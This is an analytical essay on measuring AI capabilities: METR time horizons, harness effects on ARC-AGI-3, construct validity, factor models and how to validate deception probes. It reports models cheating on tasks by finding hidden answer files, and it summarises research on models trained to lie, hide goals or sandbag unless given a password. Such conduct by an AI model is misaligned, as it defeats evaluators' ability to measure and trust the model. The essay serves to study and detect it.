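When a model cheats, the evaluator can't see whether it would have succeeded honestly, so 11.3 hours is not necessarily more accurate than the other estimates. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a ten-hour task, solves it honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With a slope of 0.6 and no other data, these rates correspond to horizons of 1 hour, 5 hours and 41 hours.

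If the evaluator has caught every cheat, the rate at which the model could have solved the task honestly is between 20% and 70%. It is 20% only if the model would have failed all five of the attempts where it cheated. The middle figure of 40% is right if the model was as likely to cheat on attempts it would have solved as on ones it wouldn't. If the model cheats mainly when it gets stuck, excluding those attempts makes it look better than it is. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding the cheating also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

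The usual rule of counting cheats as failures also mixes what a model can do with what it is inclined to do. METR believes that the prompt and the exact wording of the task affect how often models cheat, so a firmer instruction might lengthen GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon without any change to the model. Counting cheats as successes can overstate a model's software engineering ability, since real work doesn't usually come with the answer in a hidden file. It makes more sense for someone worried about models that break out of their restrictions, because finding that file is a skill such a model could use.

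METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.) METR's judgement is sensible, but anyone who uses the trend to estimate a model's horizon can't then count that model as new evidence for the trend.

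### Whose hours, and are they a unit?

The hours in a time horizon also depend on how METR combined people's times and whom it timed. METR uses the geometric mean. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. Kwa says that switching to the ordinary average would raise METR's figures by about 25%. The people timed were skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and Kwa accepts that top engineers would have been faster. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the sample was very small and biased towards METR's peers.

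METR also leaves failed human attempts out of the average. If a person gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, so keeping only the successes makes tasks look shorter. Kwa defends the choice by saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. The correction for noise lowers the figure for Opus 4.6 by about as much, so it isn't clear whether the official 12 hours is too high or too low, even on METR's own tasks.

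In 2025, Marcus praised the care that went into METR's tasks in *The latest AI scaling graph*, but called the graph's premise flawed because it defines a problem's difficulty by how long a human expert takes. Better timing wouldn't answer this objection. METR concedes in its own analysis that human time is "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for a model.

Human time is a good proxy for difficulty only if tasks that take people longer also tend to be harder for models. They do within METR's suite, since the curves wouldn't fit otherwise, but the relationship doesn't hold across different kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, such as clicking the right thing on a screen, partly because models have poor vision. A 12-hour horizon divided by 40 is 18 minutes. Kwa estimates that Claude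 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. He also mentions SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. Price should roughly reflect an engineer's hours, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

Reading progress off the chart requires a stronger assumption, that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. He let the data determine how human time converts to difficulty for AIs, instead of setting a task's difficulty to log t. The resulting curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people much longer are hardly any harder for the models.

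In a made-up example, a 3-minute task has a difficulty of 2.0, a 30-minute task 2.2 and a 5-hour task 4.5. A model at the first level needs 0.2 more units of ability to reach the second and another 2.3 to reach the third, but METR's chart shows both steps as a tenfold increase in the horizon. According to Lee, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 had one of 40 minutes in December 2024. If Fithian is right, much of that rise took place where a longer horizon required little extra ability, and another tenfold increase from o1 onwards would represent a larger improvement.

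Fithian keeps hours as the unit and recommends publishing plots like his beside the scores. One could instead drop human time and estimate difficulty entirely from the models' results, as latent capability indices do, but then the score would no longer be in a unit people know from their own work.

### What twelve hours doesn't mean

Kwa explains that a 12-hour horizon means a model can replace 12 hours of human labour, done by one person from start to finish, with a 50% success rate. The most common misreading is that the model can work alone for 12 hours. The model usually finishes much sooner than a person would, and the formula doesn't include its running time.

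A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that people can hand over every task shorter than 12 hours. Kwa points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are serious or hard to notice. METR's tasks are also well defined and automatically graded. Most need no knowledge of a larger project, and none involve back-and-forth with a manager or colleague. So it isn't clear whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace an employee on a three-year project, since nothing in the task suite specifies how much feedback the employee would get.

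Records of real work suggest the difference is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that Google and OpenAI had published about coding agents in their own research. He estimated that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long for Google and 16 minutes long for OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, even though Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap may arise because researchers who know their own code can finish a task far faster than the outside professionals METR timed. Naam cites an estimate of up to tenfold for this effect, which would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

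Naam also argues that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly than the forecasts. Whether they are depends on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, reports that between March and October its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we put the two groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, METR's formula gives these horizons:

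| Success rate | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changed, because the fitted slope fell from 1.0 to about 0.66. This is a rough calculation from two points, and every value in the table lies below or near the bottom of the range OpenAI reported. Researchers may also have assigned harder work as the agents improved. But the calculation shows how an optimist and a sceptic could apply the same formula correctly to the same data and disagree about whether progress is fast.

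OpenAI's figures also vary with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for systems that serve models to users. A single horizon for "AI research" would depend on the mix of tasks, as any average score does.

### Why the trend is sturdier than the values

Kwa's main reply to such criticism is that the important result was always the long-run trend, not the horizon of any single model. He stands by that trend, which the original paper put at one doubling every six to seven months. He says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5, officially 4 hours 49 minutes, is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. That uncertainty hardly affects the trend, because horizons have grown by a factor of thousands since GPT-2.

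The argument is sound for errors that affect all tasks alike. If every human time should be half as long, log t falls by the same amount for every task, each model's h is halved, and the ratio between any two horizons stays the same. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

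Errors that grow with task length are more troublesome. Suppose METR has the right lengths for tasks up to two hours but estimates that four-hour tasks take eight. A measured rise from one minute to eight hours in three years would be 8.9 doublings, or one every 4.0 months. The real rise, to four hours, would be 7.9 doublings, or one every 4.6 months, so the error changes the long-run trend only slightly. But if the last part of the measured rise, from two hours to eight, took eight months, it would look like two doublings when there was really one, and recent progress would look twice as fast as it was.

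Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham raised this problem, since most of the longer tasks have estimated lengths instead of measured ones. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't rule out. So Kwa's defence supports the claim that horizons have grown exponentially since 2019 better than the claim that growth has sped up. METR revised its suite in January 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, the revised data show growth of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

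METR extended the suite again in November 2026, with new evaluations published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now have a horizon of about a human working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update adds much longer tasks, which should help to bracket the horizons of the strongest models. But the task lengths are again estimates, so Cunningham's worry still applies.

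METR also tested models on work that needs more judgement. It had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks with automatic graders wouldn't have revealed either weakness.

### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

A language model can't open a file or make a move in a game unless some software passes its output on and returns the result. This software, the harness, also controls what the model sees of its earlier work. METR's horizons depend on a harness too, but a set of puzzle games is the clearest example of how much the harness can matter.

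ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. For each level, the score compares the number of actions a model takes with the median number among the people who completed it. Like METR's human times, this baseline excludes people who failed, which makes the standard harder to meet. People can solve every game, yet OpenAI estimates from the logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

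In September 2026 the benchmark's makers tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both results on the day of its launch. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
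| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the model writes notes and chooses which ones to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense the earlier part of a long conversation instead of cutting it off.

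OpenAI had explained the difference in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing these two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but the explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's own test of Astra later gave a result in the same direction.

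Many people then compared scores from different harnesses. The most widely spread comparison was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made this comparison too. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

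TNW concludes that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. The 62.7% is also the score of a model combined with software, in this case the Standard harness, and it depends on that harness's rules about memory. According to OpenAI, its models learn in training to keep their reasoning as they work, so a harness that discards it tests them in a condition they weren't trained for. A rival model that learned to write everything down might lose much less of its score under the same harness.

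Subtracting scores can't separate the model's contribution from the harness's, because the harness doesn't add a fixed amount. In the table, moving Astra to the Provider Adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and 81 at low effort. The benefit of a better memory depends on how the model uses it. We can still attribute a pattern of results to Astra, such as that it solves nearly everything at any level of effort when its reasoning is preserved, and much less when it isn't.

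ARC Prize now reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness tests every company's models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It doesn't claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model performs with the tools its developer built for it. The Standard score is more useful for comparing models, as long as readers remember that the same conditions may not suit every model equally well.

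The best available harness matters more for safety decisions, because users won't limit themselves to the minimal one. TNW notes that the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can use. Outsiders can build harnesses too. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims to have reached 99.95% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scores 30.16% on the official leaderboard. If that self-reported figure holds up, a developer who judged Opus 5 by the leaderboard would have badly underestimated what users could get it to do.

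## How probes and benchmarks are shown to be valid

Even if we know exactly which harness produced Astra's 62.7%, we may still not know whether puzzle games without instructions measure the ability to learn something new. This is a question of construct validity, which psychologists have worked on since the 1950s because they had tests with names like "reasoning" and "anxiety" but no way to compare the scores with reasoning or anxiety directly.

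From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked on what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test, and found that it had to distinguish four types of validity. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave the classic account of one of them, construct validity. Researchers now look for several kinds of evidence, which a deception probe can illustrate:

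- Content validity: the test items cover everything the construct includes. A deception test made up entirely of false statements leaves out misleading truths.
- Criterion validity: the scores go with a separately measured outcome that matters, such as what investigators find when they look into a suspicious reply.
- Convergent validity: the scores correlate with other measures of the same construct, or of constructs that should go with it.
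- Discriminant validity: the scores don't correlate with measures of unrelated things, such as the length of the reply.
- Incremental validity: the scores improve on the predictions that a simpler measure already gives.

Convergent evidence can mislead because two methods may share a mistake. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, though in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction.

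### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of stated relations among constructs and observations. This applies the holist view of meaning to psychological tests. A small network for deception might include the claims that a model deceives less when the user can check what it says and that deception is unrelated to reply length. Researchers validate a test by checking whether its scores show the stated relations.

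With this account, people can use a term precisely before they know what underlies it, and they can identify which results would count against the test. But a network can fit more than one thing. If models in a study deceive only when instructed to, "intention to deceive" and "instruction to deceive" will have the same correlations with everything else. The psychologist Denny Borsboom doubts that networks can single out more than a few psychological terms, if any. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendation to quantify validity with such networks, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

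The inferential account, which Samuel Messick proposed in 1989 and Michael Kane later refined, treats validity as a property of what people conclude from a score and do with it. A probe may be good enough to choose 200 transcripts for people to read but not to stop a release. The probe's users have to set out each step from its output to the decision and support it. The account is close to what a safety team needs, and it doesn't require anyone to settle whether deception is a single real property. But it stretches validity to include nearly everything, even the ethics of using the test, and gives little help with saying what the test measures. Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network.

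In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. By this definition, a probe that responds to the instruction to deceive isn't a valid measure of intent, however well its scores correlate with intent in the data. The definition also separates what validity is from how people find out whether a test is valid.

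The definition's requirement that the attribute exist is a demanding one for "reasoning" or "deception" in a language model. The second condition, read literally, is weak, because a probe would meet it even if deception changed its output only slightly and writing style changed it a great deal. A developer would still need to know how much of the variation in the output comes from deception.

### Reasoning and its neighbours

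*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. Unlike the causal account, theirs doesn't claim that capabilities exist inside the model, and it defines words like "reasoning" more fully than the inferential account does. Nomological networks are also easier to test on language models than on people, because a researcher can give the same model any number of tests.

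His example is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels. Narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence, are at the bottom. Broad capabilities, such as reasoning and working memory, are in the middle, and a general factor at the top accounts for the correlations among them. To measure reasoning in language models, researchers would work in four steps:

1. They write down the network. Reasoning consists of certain tasks, should rise with working memory, and should be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
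2. They design a benchmark for each task. An item might ask for the number after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and count 21 as correct.
3. They define the reasoning score as a weighted average of the task scores, and check its correlations with other capabilities against the network.
4. If the correlations don't match, they revise the benchmarks or the network.

There is some evidence that the human relations don't carry over to language models. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) reports that Ilić and Gignac assigned the tasks on a public leaderboard to capabilities from this theory and couldn't get an acceptable fit for 591 language models. The statistical model that did fit had one factor that influenced every test, and another that mixed reading and writing with specialised knowledge. Kearns concludes that researchers shouldn't transfer whole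 theories of human cognition to language models. Freiesleben could reply that nobody had designed the leaderboard's tasks with this theory in mind. He recommends suspecting the benchmarks first when theory and data conflict. That is reasonable when a benchmark is visibly flawed, but doing it routinely would protect a mistaken theory.

There is also some tension between Freiesleben's reasons for starting with the human theory. He does so partly because it is well supported and partly because it keeps "reasoning" close to its ordinary meaning. But he accepts that the network for language models may turn out to be different, and on his account that would change the word's meaning. He notes that some studies suggest models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. If researchers respond by dropping the link between the two, their network will fit better, but readers will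 still assume that a good reasoner can keep track of a long argument.

A lab could avoid this by defining reasoning only by the list of reasoning tasks and treating its correlations with other capabilities as hypotheses about models. A low working memory score would then be a finding about the model, not a reason to doubt that it reasons. This gives up part of Cronbach and Meehl's account, in which a construct's relations to other constructs help define it.

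Freiesleben thinks interpretability results are still too fragmentary to supply the causes that Borsboom asks for, since researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers. There are also difficulties that better tools alone wouldn't remove.

Borsboom's condition requires deception to influence a probe's score, but adding the probe's direction to the activation can only show influence the other way. A probe computes w·x, so adding αw to the activation x raises that sum by α‖w‖² whatever the model is doing. If the model then deceives more often, the direction influences deception. To test Borsboom's condition, a researcher would have to change whether the model deceives by some other means, such as giving it something to gain, and see whether the score changes while the wording stays about the same.

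People mostly want to use benchmarks to compare models, but explaining one model's score doesn't explain why another model's score is different. Suppose researchers find the components that carry out deduction in one model, and switching them off lowers its score from 80% to 30%. Its score evidently depends on them. But another model may have equally good components and score only 60% because it contains less information about the subjects in the questions.

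### One ability behind several scores

The simplest way to write down the idea that several tests measure one ability is the one-factor model:

xⱼ = λⱼθ + εⱼ

Here xⱼ is a language model's score on test j, and θ is its ability. The loading λⱼ is how strongly the score depends on ability, and εⱼ is everything else that affects the score, from odd phrasing to luck. Researchers usually standardise the scores and θ to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the ε's are unrelated to θ and to one another, two tests' scores correlate only because both depend on θ, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Ability then accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in the first test's scores and 0.7², or 49%, in the second's.

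Researchers observe only the correlations and have to infer the loadings from them. A correlation of 0.56 fits loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, but it also fits 1 and 0.56. Suppose a third test correlates at 0.40 with the first test and at 0.35 with the second. Then the first test's loading, λ₁, satisfies λ₁² = 0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35 = 0.64, so λ₁ is 0.8. But three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations, so a perfect fit to three tests isn't evidence for the model. With four tests the model can fail, because it requires r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ to be equal, where r₁₂ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2. If the fourth test has a loading of 0.6, all three products are 0.168.

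Even if a model passes this test, that doesn't establish what θ is. If all four tests used multiple-choice questions, θ could partly be skill at multiple choice.

### Is the general factor just size?

Kearns fitted models of this kind, with five factors instead of one, to the results of 4,395 open language models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The tasks include spotting sarcasm, evaluating logical expressions and keeping track of shuffled objects. Language models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.64.

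In an ordinary factor model, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variance that all the factors explained together. Earlier researchers had interpreted a factor like this as general ability. Kearns thinks it mostly reflects model size, because it rises with the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), and parameter count accounts for 47% of the factor's variance.

In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, each capability can depend on the logarithm of the number of parameters, and scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability increases, rather than a straight line. Three factors replace the single dominant one, and they account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. Kearns associates them with simple counting and parsing, reasoning and common sense, and keeping track of several steps.

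Including size may have contributed little to this result. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve without size, the three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Adding size improved two criteria that weigh fit against complexity, but worsened the absolute fit.

Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time, fitting each method to the weaker 80% of models on that task, and predicting the scores of the stronger 20%. The structured model had a lower average error than a rival method based on principal components (1.156 versus 1.473). The difference isn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from a single task on sequences of events.

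The evidence doesn't show that the general factor is only a proxy for size. A vocabulary test given to children between 4 and 16 will track their age closely, but it still measures vocabulary. Likewise, larger language models may really be better at most things. After Kearns removed the effect of size from every task, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so something besides size must make models that do well on one task do well on others. It might be a general ability, better training data, or the multiple-choice format that all 19 tasks share. We can't tell which from the factor model, but tasks in other formats would help.

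### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It is a one-factor model with an S-shaped curve. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the predicted score is

σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is the sigmoid function. A program chooses all the C's, D's and α's together so that the predictions come close to the actual scores. METR's time-horizon curve has nearly the same form, but Epoch estimates difficulty from the models' own scores instead of human working time. The formula depends only on differences between C and D, so Epoch also has to choose a zero point and a unit.

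The fit allows comparisons between models that never took the same benchmark, provided that other models connect them. A model's value also depends on the rest of the data, so it can change even when the model doesn't. Suppose, for simplicity, that every slope is 1 and the program fits the log odds by least squares. A score of 50% then puts a model's value at the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 73% puts it one unit higher.

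Suppose model X scores 73% on two benchmarks and model A scores 50% on both, which puts X one unit ahead. If we add a third benchmark to the fit and both models score 50% on it, X's estimated lead shrinks to 0.67, the average of 1, 1 and 0.

Adding a new model can also change the estimated gap between two existing models. Suppose X took only benchmark P and scored 73%, while A took only benchmark Q and scored 50%. Model B took both and scored 50% on each, so P and Q look equally difficult and X is one unit ahead of A. Model E then scores 50% on P and 73% on Q, which suggests that P is one unit harder. The fit averages the evidence from B and E and makes P half a unit harder, so X is now 1.5 units ahead of A, although nobody retested either model.

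Neither change is an error, because more data should improve the estimates. But anyone who measures progress by subtracting one value from another should take both from the same fit. The meaning of C also depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes. If most of them tested mathematics and programming, C would mainly reflect those skills, even if the fit were close.

### What most benchmarks leave out

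*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how well benchmark designers support their claims. The team began with 46,114 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

Almost every article had a weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 12% took their items only from data that was easy to get. Only 16% of the articles gave margins of error or used statistical tests to compare models, and only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

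Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator, to illustrate the problem with borrowed items. Its questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score doesn't predict its performance on problems with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

The review makes eight recommendations to benchmark designers. They should define the phenomenon being measured, keep unrelated skills such as formatting out of the score, sample items that represent the task, and acknowledge the limits of reused data. They should also check whether the items appeared in the models' training data, use statistical methods, analyse the models' errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. For example, if error analysis finds that most failures on a reasoning benchmark come from answers in the wrong format, the score partly measures formatting.

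The percentages are approximate, because when Bean and colleagues had two reviewers read 46 of the articles independently, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without submitting to a conference, and those often matter in release decisions.

### A validation plan for a deception probe

A probe labelled "deception" may instead be detecting non-compliance, meaning that the model departs from what the prompt asks for. Natarajan and colleagues suspected that their general probe detected something like this, and most of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested did worse than guessing when honesty and compliance conflicted.

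The lab should first write down its definition and the relations it expects, before anyone sees a score. It then needs replies in which deception and non-compliance vary independently. For a coding assistant whose software test has failed, these are the four combinations:

| | Follows the prompt | Departs from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Told to hide the failure, and hides it | Told to report frankly, but hides the failure |
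| Honest | Told to report frankly, and does | Told to hide the failure, but admits it |

With equal numbers of each combination, the two traits are uncorrelated. Examples of a model concealing a failure after being told to be frank are the hardest to collect, and the doubts about labelling strategic deception apply most to them.

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing the correlations. For the probe, the lab could use these six measures:

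| Method | Deception | Non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The probe that the lab wants to label | A second probe, trained on whether replies follow instructions |
| Follow-up questions | Asked later, the model says whether its reply was meant to mislead | Asked later, the model says whether its reply did what the prompt asked |
| Behaviour | The model's actions show that it knew about the failure, while its reply denies it | A program checks the reply against the instruction |

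Suppose both probes have a loading of 0.8, both sets of follow-up questions 0.7, and both behavioural checks 0.9. The factor model then predicts the following correlations for the deception probe, depending on what it tracks. In the last column, both probes respond only to the length of the reply, which is unrelated to either trait.

| Correlation of the deception probe with | If it tracks deception | If it tracks non-compliance | If both probes track length |
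|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions about deception | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Deceptive behaviour | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| The non-compliance probe | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Follow-up questions about non-compliance | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Non-compliant behaviour | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |

If the true correlation were zero, the correlation measured on 400 independent replies would usually fall between about −0.10 and 0.10, so the lab could easily tell these patterns apart. Real results will probably be mixed. If the probe correlated at 0.35 with deceptive behaviour and at 0.30 with non-compliant behaviour, it would carry some information about deception, but its label would mislead anyone who relied on it. The lab could also use the four combinations to recognise a probe that tracks the instruction to hide the failure. That instruction precedes half of the deceptive replies and half of the honest ones, so such a probe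 would correlate at about zero with both traits. But the lab couldn't tell a deception probe from one that detects any false statement, whether or not it is meant to mislead, because every deceptive reply here contains a false statement and no honest reply does.

The methods must not share a source of error. If the same language model grades the answers to follow-up questions and interprets the behaviour, its mistakes will raise the correlation between the two. Agreement with human graders isn't enough to show the grader is sound, as the speed-dating example illustrates. Pita recommends dividing a construct into parts, having the grader quote the text that supports each part, and combining the results by a stated rule. For strategic deception, the parts could be that the reply would give the user a false belief, that the model had information to the contrary, and that the false belief served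 some outcome. The grader would label a reply deceptive only if all three were present. If a label turned out to be wrong, the lab could see which part had failed.

Borsboom's account requires that deception cause the probe's scores, which correlations alone don't show, so the lab should also vary the model's motive to deceive. It could offer the model a benefit for concealing the failure in a randomly chosen half of the cases and compare the probe's scores on similarly worded replies. If the benefit raises the scores of honest replies as much as those of deceptive ones, the probe is responding to the temptation rather than to deception.

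To test criterion validity, the lab should fix the threshold and then run the probe on replies from actual use. Investigators should look into the flagged replies and a random sample of the unflagged ones, since any deception the probe missed will be among the unflagged replies. If they find no deception in 300 randomly chosen unflagged replies, the true rate among unflagged replies is probably below 1%, but if deception is rare, the probe could still be missing most of it.

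### Does a probe add anything to asking?

A probe can pass these checks and still be unnecessary if the developer can get the same information by asking the model. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied both approaches at Anthropic in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, using five settings in which Claude models say things they apparently know to be false. In one, the model answers multiple-choice questions wrongly if the user seems to want to cause harm. In another, the model had been trained to follow an encrypted instruction and deny that the instruction existed. The other three were a model with a hidden goal, a model that does badly at mathematics unless the prompt contains a password, and the MASK benchmark.

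Wang and colleagues counted any statement that the model believes to be false as a lie, whether or not it was meant to deceive anyone. They quoted the conversation back to the model in a new prompt and had it rate how likely the text was to contain a false statement. The ratings reached an average AUROC of 0.82, and a version of the model with extra training in honesty reached 0.88. Asking the model within the original conversation worked less well.

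The probes did worse. Wang and colleagues tested a probe on role-play using the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The method had an AUROC of 0.964 in the original work on Llama 3.3 70B, but only 0.696 on Claude Haiku 3.5. Using only the last token of each reply and trying many layers and settings raised the best result to 0.816. The probes also did poorly on the model with the hidden goal, and Wang and colleagues then stopped pursuing them.

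This is some evidence against relying on probes alone, but the scores aren't directly comparable. The average of 0.82 for asking covers all five settings, four of which are based on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The probe results of 0.696 and 0.816 come from a separate role-play dataset. Wang and colleagues also warn that some techniques that did badly might improve with more development.

The results also don't show whether the probe has incremental validity, meaning whether it improves on asking the model alone, because Wang and colleagues didn't report a score that combines the probe with the model's answers. A less accurate detector can still add something if it makes different mistakes. Suppose asking catches 80 of 100 lies and the probe catches 60. The probe adds nothing if all 60 are among the 80, but if 15 of them are lies that asking missed, the two together catch 95. The combination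 will also raise more false alarms, so it should be compared with asking alone at a threshold lowered to give the same number of false alarms.

To test whether a probe improves on asking the model, a lab could fit one logistic regression that predicts lies from the model's answers and another that also uses the probe's output, then compare them in new settings. Wang and colleagues came close when they added a question about lying, with its correct answer, to each conversation and trained the probe on that answer. Adding the question didn't improve the probe overall, and the experiment didn't test whether the probe improves on asking.

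A probe would be most useful where questioning the model fails to expose a lie. Some of these models had been trained to lie but not to defend their lies when asked about them in a different context, so they were fairly easy to catch with follow-up questions. Wang and colleagues say they made no great effort to build models that lie consistently. Such a model would also answer the follow-up questions falsely, and a probe might then detect the lie when questioning did not. This is uncertain, because both probes that Cooney and colleagues tested lost much of their accuracy on models with trained hidden beliefs.

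Internal evidence can sometimes detect lies better than asking the model. Wang and colleagues found a feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 that responds to correct multiple-choice answers. They used it to build a detector that made no mistakes in the setting with harmful questions, where it was their best method. But the lies in that setting are all wrong answers to multiple-choice questions that the model can answer, so the labels "incorrect answer" and "lie" apply to the same responses. The detector has perfect criterion validity for this kind of lie, but its success is no reason to call the feature "honesty".

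A probe that adds no accuracy may still save money, because asking the model about a conversation requires it to process that conversation a second time. A developer with a million conversations could ask only about the 20,000 with the highest probe scores. This cuts the number of questions by 98% but misses any lie that scores below the cutoff, so the developer should also ask about a random sample of the rest.

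## What happens to the meaning when the theory, the test or the model changes

A validation study tests one definition, one instrument and one model, and a year later all three may have changed. Suppose a developer publishes how many of a model's replies are deceptive. An automated monitor reads 1,000 replies and flags some of them, and reviewers count the flagged replies that meet a written definition. The count was 80 last year and is 30 this year. In between, the developer narrowed the definition to leave out role-play, replaced the monitor, and released a new model. It kept last year's replies, so it can make the changes one at a time:

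| Replies from | Monitor | Definition | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | Old | Old | 80 |
| Old model | Old | New | 60 |
| Old model | New | New | 70 |
| New model | New | New | 30 |

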